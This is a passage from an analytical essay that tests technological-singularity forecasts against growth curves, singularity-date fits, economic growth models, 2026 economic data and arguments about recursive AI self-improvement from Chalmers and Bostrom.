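In year 3 the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by less than 7 percent, the typical error in von Foerster's population data. By year 10 they differ by a factor of eleven. A forecaster with four years of slightly noisy measurements could defend any of the three, and the forecast would depend on which one they chose.

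A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by roughly the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling the shortfall is under 1 percent, and at 10 percent it is about 10 percent. If single measurements are uncertain by 7 percent, measurement error hides the shortfall until the quantity reaches about 7 percent of its ceiling. More measurements help, but the forecaster also has to estimate the starting value and the early growth rate from the same data, and small changes in those estimates can hide the shortfall for longer.

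Modis accuses Kurzweil of this mistake. He holds that everything that grows in a finite world eventually follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has taken the lower part of one for an exponential. If Modis is right, extending Kurzweil's trends to 2045 is like using the table's exponential column when growth has a ceiling of 100.

Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also objected to Kurzweil's talk of the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth supposedly turns explosive. An exponential has no knee or any other special date. Since 2^(t+10) equals 1,024 × 2^t, looking ten years further along the curve only relabels the vertical axis. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a related point about intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If researchers measured intelligence on a logarithmic scale, he observes, exponential growth would become a straight line,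 so how dramatic the growth looks depends on a choice of units that nobody has justified.

An S-curve does have something like a knee, where it begins to fall below the exponential. Modis used this to argue that only about tenfold growth remains from that point, consistent with the rule above. But the argument works only once the bend has appeared. If careful measurements show no bend, the same arithmetic implies that at least tenfold growth is still possible. Modis's principle that growth must end somewhere is surely true, but it can't be used to predict whether growth will end before or after machines far surpass people, which is the point in dispute.

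### Can new technologies keep the trend going?

Kurzweil replies to Modis that a new technology takes over as each old one levels off, so growth across the whole series stays exponential.

A chain of S-curves can produce exponential growth, but only under strict conditions. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the total grows about tenfold per decade, which is exponential. If each adds only as much as the last one did, the total grows in a straight line. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes a fixed limit. Walsh uses this last case to show that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its original intelligence. Kurzweil's projection therefore requires new technologies to arrive at regular intervals and keep raising the ceiling by a constant factor.

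In computing, four such handovers have succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to estimate whether the next will too. After n successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). With four successes in four attempts, that gives a 5/6 chance that the next handover succeeds and a 5/8 chance that the next three all do. These odds are too high, because Kurzweil picked computing for its record of successful handovers.

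A fair test would include technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives two histories that show why. A courier on horseback carried about 0.03 bits of information per second, the telegraph about 3, the first computer links 300, and optical fibre carries billions. Travel also became much faster. Magellan's ships needed more than two years to go round the world, Jules Verne's traveller 80 days, an aeroplane in 1945 two weeks, and a supersonic one less than a day. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. In 1970 both chains had an unbroken record of successors, and no one could have told from that record which would continue.

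Past shifts from one technology to the next are therefore weak evidence that another will follow. Better evidence would be a working successor that can be measured on the same scale as the old technology, has a much higher physical limit and is already falling in cost. Kurzweil partly accepts this standard. He told Kevin Drum that nobody should extend a trend without checking that new paradigms are available. A forecaster can meet the standard for a few years ahead, when the next generation of chips already exists in laboratories. For 2045, the forecaster would have to name technologies that may not have been invented yet.

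### S-curves fitted to the history of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a chain of S-curves to AI itself and concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems built between 1950 and 2023. They treat the total as a sum of waves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

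Here a₀ is a starting value, and each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ that controls how gradually it rises. The best fit has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024 and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. In this model, the current wave, based on deep learning, fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another. The total in 2040 would be about twice that of 2023.

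The fit explains 99.96 percent of the variation in the total, against 94.5 percent for a simple exponential. Cumulative counts are easier to fit closely because they never go down, but the exponential still does clearly worse.

The researchers also tried a log-periodic power law, which did almost as well. In this model, growth accelerates towards a critical date, with oscillations that quicken on the way. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants and on which lower is better, the three waves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88, a gap far too small to choose between them. So the data rule out the plain exponential but can't distinguish growth that levels off from growth that accelerates towards a finite date, which is the question the paper set out to answer.

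The predicted slowdown also depends on a turning point later than 2023, when the data end. By then the current wave had reached only about 42 percent of its fitted ceiling, and the other 58 percent is extrapolation. As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the number of AI preprints from 2008 to 2023 and found a midpoint near the end of 2024, which they took as confirmation. But both series stop in 2023 and both turning points fall just after it, so Kevin Kelly's objection that the milestone chart always puts the singularity at the present could also be raised here. The turning points for separate fields range from 2019 for data structures and algorithms to 2027 for human-computer interaction.

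Events since 2023 hardly test the forecast. The fitted wave adds about 96 systems a year at its fastest and should still add about 93 in 2026, a drop too small to detect in such a count. By 2030 it should be adding about 65 a year. The preprint curve allows a sharper test because it peaks at roughly 31,000 new papers a year and falls to about 17,000 by 2030.

The forecast already looks poor as a prediction of what AI can do. The surge in solved mathematical problems came in 2026, two years after progress was supposed to be fastest. The curve counts systems and papers regardless of how capable they are, so the surge doesn't contradict it. But the surge does show that the curve is a bad guide to whether AI is about to transform anything, since a few very strong systems could do that while the number of new ones falls.

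The model doesn't really conflict with Kurzweil's either. Its second wave has a ceiling about four times as high as the first, and the third about 26 times as high as the second. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to emerge as the third runs out. A supporter of Kurzweil could read these numbers as a chain of technologies with fast-rising ceilings. Whether the model predicts a slowdown or further acceleration depends on when the next wave comes, which can't be estimated from the fit.

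### Singularity dates from different series

If history really were heading for a single finite-time singularity, different series and later data should give about the same date. They do not.

| Source | Series | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population to 1998, plain power law | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, power law with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 |
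| Johansen and Sornette | Dow Jones share index, 1790–2000 | 2053 or 2068 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World economic output to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Another list of evolutionary and social transitions | 2016 ± 3 |

Heylighen adds a date of around 2040, based on a hyperbolic model of innovation, and Bellina and colleagues mention an earlier curve fitted to output per person that gave 2005. Kurzweil's date of 2045 falls within this range, but he did not derive it from a curve that reaches infinity.

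The population rows are the most revealing because they concern one quantity. If growth is truly hyperbolic, the date at which the curve reaches infinity stays the same as new data come in. Between the fits of 1960 and 2025, the data grew by 62 years and that date moved 57 years later, so it stayed between 60 and 70 years away. Differences in method explain some of the change, but slowing population growth would have made the date later under any of the methods. The stated margins for 2027, 2052 and 2084 don't overlap, so at least two of the three must be much too narrow.

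Johansen and Sornette estimated a date of 2052 ± 10 by adding oscillations to the power law, which brought the curve about four times closer to the population data. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, made by adding or removing a few points at either end, and all but the one ending in 1970 gave similar dates. They found it remarkable that population, output and share prices all gave dates around the middle of the century. But the fits are loose enough that power laws without oscillations gave dates between 2067 and 2078 for population and share prices.

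They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970 and argued that this supported their prediction. They wrote that friction and finite size always blunt a singularity in nature, so a slowdown 80 years before the predicted date could mean that humanity was already entering a new regime. This is a sensible way to read an equation that goes to infinity, but it makes the date hard to refute, because both acceleration and deceleration count as evidence for it.

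Their fit to share prices produced predictions that are easier to check. It put the Dow Jones index at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking values near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and it stayed far below 100,000 in 2026. As with population, the curve was fairly accurate for about two decades and then rose far above the actual figures.

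The dates projected from milestones depend heavily on technique. From the first of two lists, earlier researchers got 2029, while Bellina and colleagues got 2058. From the second, the dates were 2027 and 2016. The 2016 date had already passed when Bellina and colleagues published it, which they attribute to where the list ends. Part of the difference for the first list comes from a mistake in the new fit, which counts the ages of Modis's milestones back from 2020, although he gave them in years before 2000. This puts the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970. Counting from 2000 would move the projected date from 2058 to about 2038.

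Bellina and colleagues distrust all such dates for a deeper reason. Their equations, which describe growth as the combining of existing elements, reach infinity only if time flows continuously. When the same model moves in steps, as real births and inventions do, every step gives a finite number. Their stepwise version of the milestone model continues past its singularity, with new milestones around 2045 and 2065. They add that equations without limiting factors can't predict a slowdown, so the singular date doesn't even tell us when growth must slow by. Their population model, for example, predicts about 120 million extra people a year, but the real increase between 2020 and 2023 averaged 75 million.

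### When projection is reasonable

Extrapolation can still be useful despite these failures. Von Foerster's formula stayed within about 12 percent of the real population for almost four decades, and a planner in 1960 who used it only up to 1987 would have had good estimates.

A projection is safer when forecasters know what causes the trend and have evidence for that cause besides the curve itself. Von Foerster and colleagues attributed accelerating population growth to cooperation through technology, which probably does explain much of the fall in death rates. But they inferred its effect on growth from population totals alone. Separate records of births and deaths would have shown that the acceleration depended on birth rates staying high while death rates fell, and that no law kept birth rates high. Long-run models of economic output, which also link people, ideas and growth, need the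 same kind of independent evidence.

A projection should also cover a short period compared with the record it is based on, and for a growing quantity it makes sense to measure both in doublings. Kurzweil's computing data meet this standard fairly well. By his doubling times, computation per dollar doubled about 21 times between 1910 and 1966 alone. At the more recent pace of one doubling every two and a half years, a projection from 2026 to 2045 requires fewer than eight more doublings.

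The remaining condition is that no ceiling is in sight, but the rule about S-curves shows that this gives little assurance. If measurements are uncertain by 7 percent, a ceiling only fourteen times the present level could go undetected. With a ceiling that close, an exponential forecast would be less than 20 percent too high after two more doublings, but well over 50 percent too high after four. At the pace of graphics processors, two doublings take five years. Beyond that, a forecast of cheaper computing has to rest on what engineers know about the next chips and the limits of the materials, because a smooth past curve can't rule out such a ceiling.

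## Does economic history point towards explosive growth?

Humanity's earliest doublings of economic output may have taken thousands of years each, while a recent one took from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Economists broadly accept that growth has sped up enormously. They disagree about whether the cause of the acceleration still operates and, if not, whether AI could restart it.

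### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. A larger population should have more ideas, which everyone can use. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas.

In the simplest version of the model, output is Y = A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Kremer assumes, as Malthus did, that population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. Each level of technology therefore supports a particular population size. If α is 2/3, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

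Kremer also assumes that every person has the same chance of a useful idea, so technology improves at the rate gN, where g is a constant. Population must then grow at the rate gN/(1 − α). Because this rate is proportional to population, it gives the same hyperbolic curve that von Foerster fitted, but Kremer derives it from assumptions about farming and invention.

Kremer's fuller model includes the falling birth rates that von Foerster's equation lacked. Once technology improves faster than population can catch up, income rises above subsistence, and beyond a certain income people have fewer children. Extra output then raises incomes instead of population, and the feedback stops.

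Kremer had some evidence besides the population curve that more people produce more ideas. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If he was right, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500, and the ranking by technology matched the ranking by size. But that is only a handful of cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

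*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that theories of this kind, together with falling fertility, explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. In the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth needs a growing population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* concludes that the lack of acceleration since 1880 should not surprise anyone who accepts such a model. On this view, past acceleration gives no reason to expect more unless something other than births starts adding more minds.

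### Hanson's sequence of eras

Robin Hanson thinks economic growth has come in distinct exponential eras rather than along a smooth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits 54 estimates of world output over two million years with a few such eras, each with much faster growth than the one before. It adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

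| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next era brings a speed-up of the same size, the world economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson's estimates of when that era might begin are much less consistent. Estimates based on how much the economy grew during the hunting and farming eras put the transition in 1976 or 1996, while other comparisons of the eras gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

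The apparent regularity rests on only three speed-ups. The first compares brains with economies, and the other two depend on how Hanson divides history. He also tried a model that splits the industrial period into two eras, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent. Its last two speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold, which implies that the economy of the next era will double every one to four years. The two models' forecasts of that doubling time differ by a factor of up to about 150.

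Hanson's estimate also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, but in the abstract of a later version he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" one measured in days. The inference is weak because it rests on two or three transitions.

The model that Hanson preferred has also predicted growth badly since then. In that model, the doubling time of about 15 years that he observed in 2000 was a stage in a slow transition to 6.3 years, which would raise annual growth from under 5 percent to nearly 12. Growth has slowed instead. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate it would double in about 23 years.

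### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth curve but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) has one part that rises with output and another that is random. For instance, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Because the model gives a range of possible histories, he could assess how surprising the real one was.

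His preferred version uses estimates of output from 10,000 BCE, when it was about $1.6 billion in modern money, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He finds that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. In most simulated futures, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Other choices of data give dates from 2041 to 2060.

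Roodman called this result implausible, pointed out that it conflicts with the laws of physics, and did not present it as a forecast. He noted that the model leaves out factors such as how much people choose to invest and the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity depletes, simulated output rose steeply and then crashed to zero. He took the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode.

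The model also underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and increasingly overestimates it after 1960. A smooth curve would produce such long runs of errors in one direction if history consisted of distinct eras of growth, as Hanson believes.

Growth has fallen behind this curve. Ignoring the random part, an economy on the curve would reach infinity in 1/(0.55 × g) years, where g is its current growth rate. To get there in 2047, the world economy would have needed to grow at about 6.5 percent in 2019, but by Roodman's figures it had averaged under 4 percent since 2000. Starting from the 3.1 percent expected for 2026, the formula gives almost 60 more years.

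Another problem is that nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate it from population and an assumed income near subsistence. The long record therefore mostly reflects population, and Roodman's model fitted to population alone gives a median date of 2175. Kremer's explanation accounts for both the acceleration in population growth and its end.

### The slowdown since 1970

The economist Robert Gordon argues that growth in the United States has already passed its peak. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he attributes the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to a cluster of inventions that could happen only once. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970, while computers and the internet mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work.

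His main evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. It grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by less than 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994. Its growth recovered to about 1 percent during the internet boom, then slowed to 0.4 percent between 2004 and 2014. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this a great economic mystery. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes the passage.

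The slowdown may be less mysterious if productivity doesn't naturally grow by a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it rises by roughly constant amounts. If productivity rises by 2 units a year, it grows by 2 percent when it is at 100, but by only 1 percent when it is at 200. The yearly additions became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed roughly constant in between. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that additive growth also matches professional economists' forecasts better than exponential growth does.

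These findings are strong evidence against the view that growth will explode simply because it used to accelerate. They are weaker evidence against the argument that AI will cause an explosion, because Gordon's case concerns what human inventors have achieved, and Philippon's series contains three jumps that one would not have predicted from its earlier data.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

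William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) what would show up in the statistics if computers were about to set off runaway growth. In his model, the answer depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with computers and software, which he calls information capital.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily businesses can replace labour with machines. If it is above 1, businesses respond to falling machine prices by buying so many more machines that machines take up a growing share of total spending. Since machines improve quickly and can help to produce more machines, economic growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and economic growth slows towards the growth rate of the workforce. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10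 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast only after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of them, along with other indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation. The last column shows its July 2026 assessment.

| What a coming singularity requires | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
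|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1 | Unclear: estimates are close to 1 | Not tracked, too hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Failed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Passed | Still rising |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Failed | Not tracked, could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Passed | Software and research share still rising |
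| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | Failed | Not tracked yet |

Even the two tests that were passed gave Nordhaus little reason to expect a singularity soon. He defined it as growth above 20 percent a year, which in his simulation arrives when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at the pace of recent decades, it would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate.

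Some of the tests are weaker than they look. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because a self-expanding economy of machines might eventually get more output from each machine, which would lower the ratio. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

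The lab rates the rises in capital's share and in software and research as "strong evidence" of a transformation. But it compares each series with a forecast that stays at the 2010 level, so a long-running trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Both trends began well before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change if a singularity were under way, stayed within its usual range, and the lab found no decisive evidence overall.

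### Machines in place of extra people

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain how AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. Rich societies don't turn extra income into extra workers, but they would if AI systems could do everything human workers do, because they could spend the income on chips to run more of these systems. More output would pay for more digital workers, some of which would do research, and their ideas would raise output again.

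In their model, output is Y = A·K^β, where A is productivity and K is all capital, including the machines that replace labour. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, but the best estimate for the US economy implies that doubling research effort still raises productivity by about 25 percent in the long run. An economy that doubled both capital and research effort would then produce about 2.5 times as much. Growth is hyperbolic whenever doubling the inputs more than doubles output.

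The result holds for any β above 0.68, not just β = 1, so it allows for a moderate shortage of land or other inputs that people can't make more of.

Their second argument requires no new ideas. They estimated that running an AI equivalent to a human worker might cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year just by adding digital workers. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also a plausible estimate, the argument fails until hardware gets cheaper.

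Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive" growth as more than 30 percent a year, and think there is about an even chance of it by 2100. Their economics is fairly standard, and most of the uncertainty is about whether machines can replace workers across nearly the whole economy.

### Tasks that resist automation

The main economic objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate and limit how fast the rest of the economy can grow. Even if a computer could design a bridge in a second, somebody would still have to pour the concrete. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that as some things get cheaper, spending shifts towards those that don't. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the remaining tasks are essential.

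Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much such bottlenecks limit output. Suppose machines supply unlimited amounts of all but a fraction f of tasks. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative and measures how much a shortage of one task limits the value of the others. With ρ = −1, a fairly typical value, output rises a hundredfold if a tenth of tasks cannot be automated, fourfold if half cannot, and by about 56 percent if four-fifths cannot.

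The hundredfold figure is so large because the calculation assumes that every freed worker and resource moves to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much input. In practice, accountants can't all become plumbers, at least not quickly, and machines can't supply unlimited amounts of anything. If AI increased the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold.

Even a hundredfold rise would be a single jump, after which growth would slow again. It would count as explosive only if it happened within about seventeen years. A hundredfold rise over fifty years would mean growth of just under 10 percent a year, still several times the usual rate in rich countries.

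Bottlenecks limit growth permanently only if some essential tasks are never automated. In the 2026 model from *Data-Driven Automation*, capital and labour start out as complements, so Nordhaus's first test would give a negative result. But machines can replace people within any single task, and they keep improving as they gather data. That eventually outweighs the bottlenecks, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Today's elasticity of substitution therefore can't settle the question, because AI could change that elasticity.

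### What the 2026 figures can show

The US economy produced just over $30 trillion in the year to September 2026, and workers received about 60 percent of it, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that output was still growing at about its historical average rate, with no break in the trend of output per hour worked.

Faster output growth would not by itself show that AI was raising productivity, because data centres count towards output as soon as companies build them, even if their AI never makes anyone more productive. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that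 multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is evidence of what investors believe, and they may be wrong.

Economists disagree about how to interpret the productivity data. In February 2026, Fortune quoted a Capital Economics analyst who thought AI had contributed substantially to productivity, because output in information technology had risen while employment fell. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against counting on productivity gains from AI, which the Congressional Budget Office has already added to its forecasts.

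AI use is probably still too limited to give either side clear evidence in productivity data. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of US work hours in mid-2025. If it made those hours a third more productive, overall output per hour would have risen by about 2 percent in total over several years. Use has grown since, but an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

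In September 2026 economists at Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The economists attach no probability to any of the three and say that the scenarios are not predictions. In October Clark told the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok that output could approach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the most extreme scenario in the published economic model, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) attributed it to an "internal AI model".

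| US economy at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI affects | | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output, trillions of dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Output compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

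The $44 trillion is almost 50% more than today's output of just over $30 trillion. But a chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) shows output growing to $33.6 trillion without AI, so AI would make output about a third higher than it would otherwise be. Labour's share of income falls below half only in the extreme scenario.

Even in that scenario, nearly all the extra growth comes from automating office and professional work, which is the kind of one-time jump that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, not a singularity. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent higher than without AI, because physical tasks hold research back and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues say the model therefore can't generate a singularity and probably understates the effect on innovation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

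According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

Figures for 2026 can't settle that disagreement. All three scenarios start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026, and before then they differ by only a few tenths of a percent of output. Almost all the divergence comes after 2027. A strong quarter, a small fall in labour's share or no visible acceleration would therefore be compatible with all three scenarios.

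## Is self-improving AI a better argument than past trends?

Many defenders of the singularity now base their case on recursive self-improvement instead of trend curves. In this process, AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, with or without human help. Yudkowsky made this change. In a 1996 essay, he predicted a singularity by 2021, based on the steady doubling of computer speed. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing both the date and the reasoning, as David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Chalmers also distrusted hardware trends. He thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, and chip speeds don't show how close researchers are to finding them.

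The argument from self-improving AI doesn't depend on past trends continuing, but it does require a reason to think that each improvement makes the next one possible. Many improvements don't. A chess program that learns from its own games gets better at chess but no better at writing chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the point that self-improvement is recursive only if it increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task.

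### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, by "AI+" one more intelligent than any human, and by "AI++" a superintelligence. He has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

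It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a fairly slow process. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, because counting it would make the conclusion almost trivial.

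Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and only beings who had that luck would be around to discuss it.

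The second premise relies on "extendible" methods, meaning those that easily yield more intelligent systems when improved. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain simulation may have the same limit, since a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far he has been right. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) points out that modern systems improve as developers add computing power, data and better algorithms.

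The third premise is a more exact version of Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some amount, δ. If it can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and every successor can do the same, the process eventually leads to superintelligence. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

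If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who began the process. But if the gain halves each time, as in Walsh's example, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail in this way.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, or about half a century at one a year. Chalmers expects the later generations to be quick, on the separate assumption that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

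Chalmers accepts that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence and would probably fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it without referring to intelligence. This version requires a capacity that helps to create more of itself and is linked to other capacities people care about. One of his examples is programming ability. Good programmers may be able to write systems that program better than they do, and if programming ability is linked to scientific reasoning, both would grow.

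This version is easier to test, because people can measure how well a system programs. It also allows for machines becoming astonishing programmers without getting much better at making peace. Chalmers took both kinds of failure seriously, but thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build successors.

### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis behind his third premise. He argues that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing as important.

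Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that progress was rapid then, because the thesis needs proportionate gains to continue through many generations. Thorstad also points out that Chalmers shifts from discussing intelligence to discussing design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The early computers had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are not an example of a designer producing a better designer.

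Both criticisms succeed. Chalmers can avoid the slide by using the version of his argument about programming ability, but he would still need evidence that better programmers keep producing proportionately better programmers.

In 2012 he answered 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition requires every step to be at least δ. That answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether machines will keep improving by that much. Chalmers had no decisive argument that they would. He suspected that the prospects for a full singularity depended largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

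Chalmers also had a fallback argument that doesn't require the thesis: machines only slightly cleverer than people could still be far faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He suggested it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. But the project also depended on physical work, such as enriching uranium, that faster thinking could not have done. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them builders and plant operators.

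A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought a defender could answer that human brains have limits that AI design may not share. He may be right, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument does not establish an explosion by itself, because whether one improvement leads to another depends on the activity.

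### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made the assumptions about those facts explicit. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. The formula is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about these two quantities.

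In Bostrom's illustration, the crossover is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. Outside effort, c, stays constant, and Bostrom supposes that before the crossover it doubles the system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. Constant effort can do this only if improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/I.

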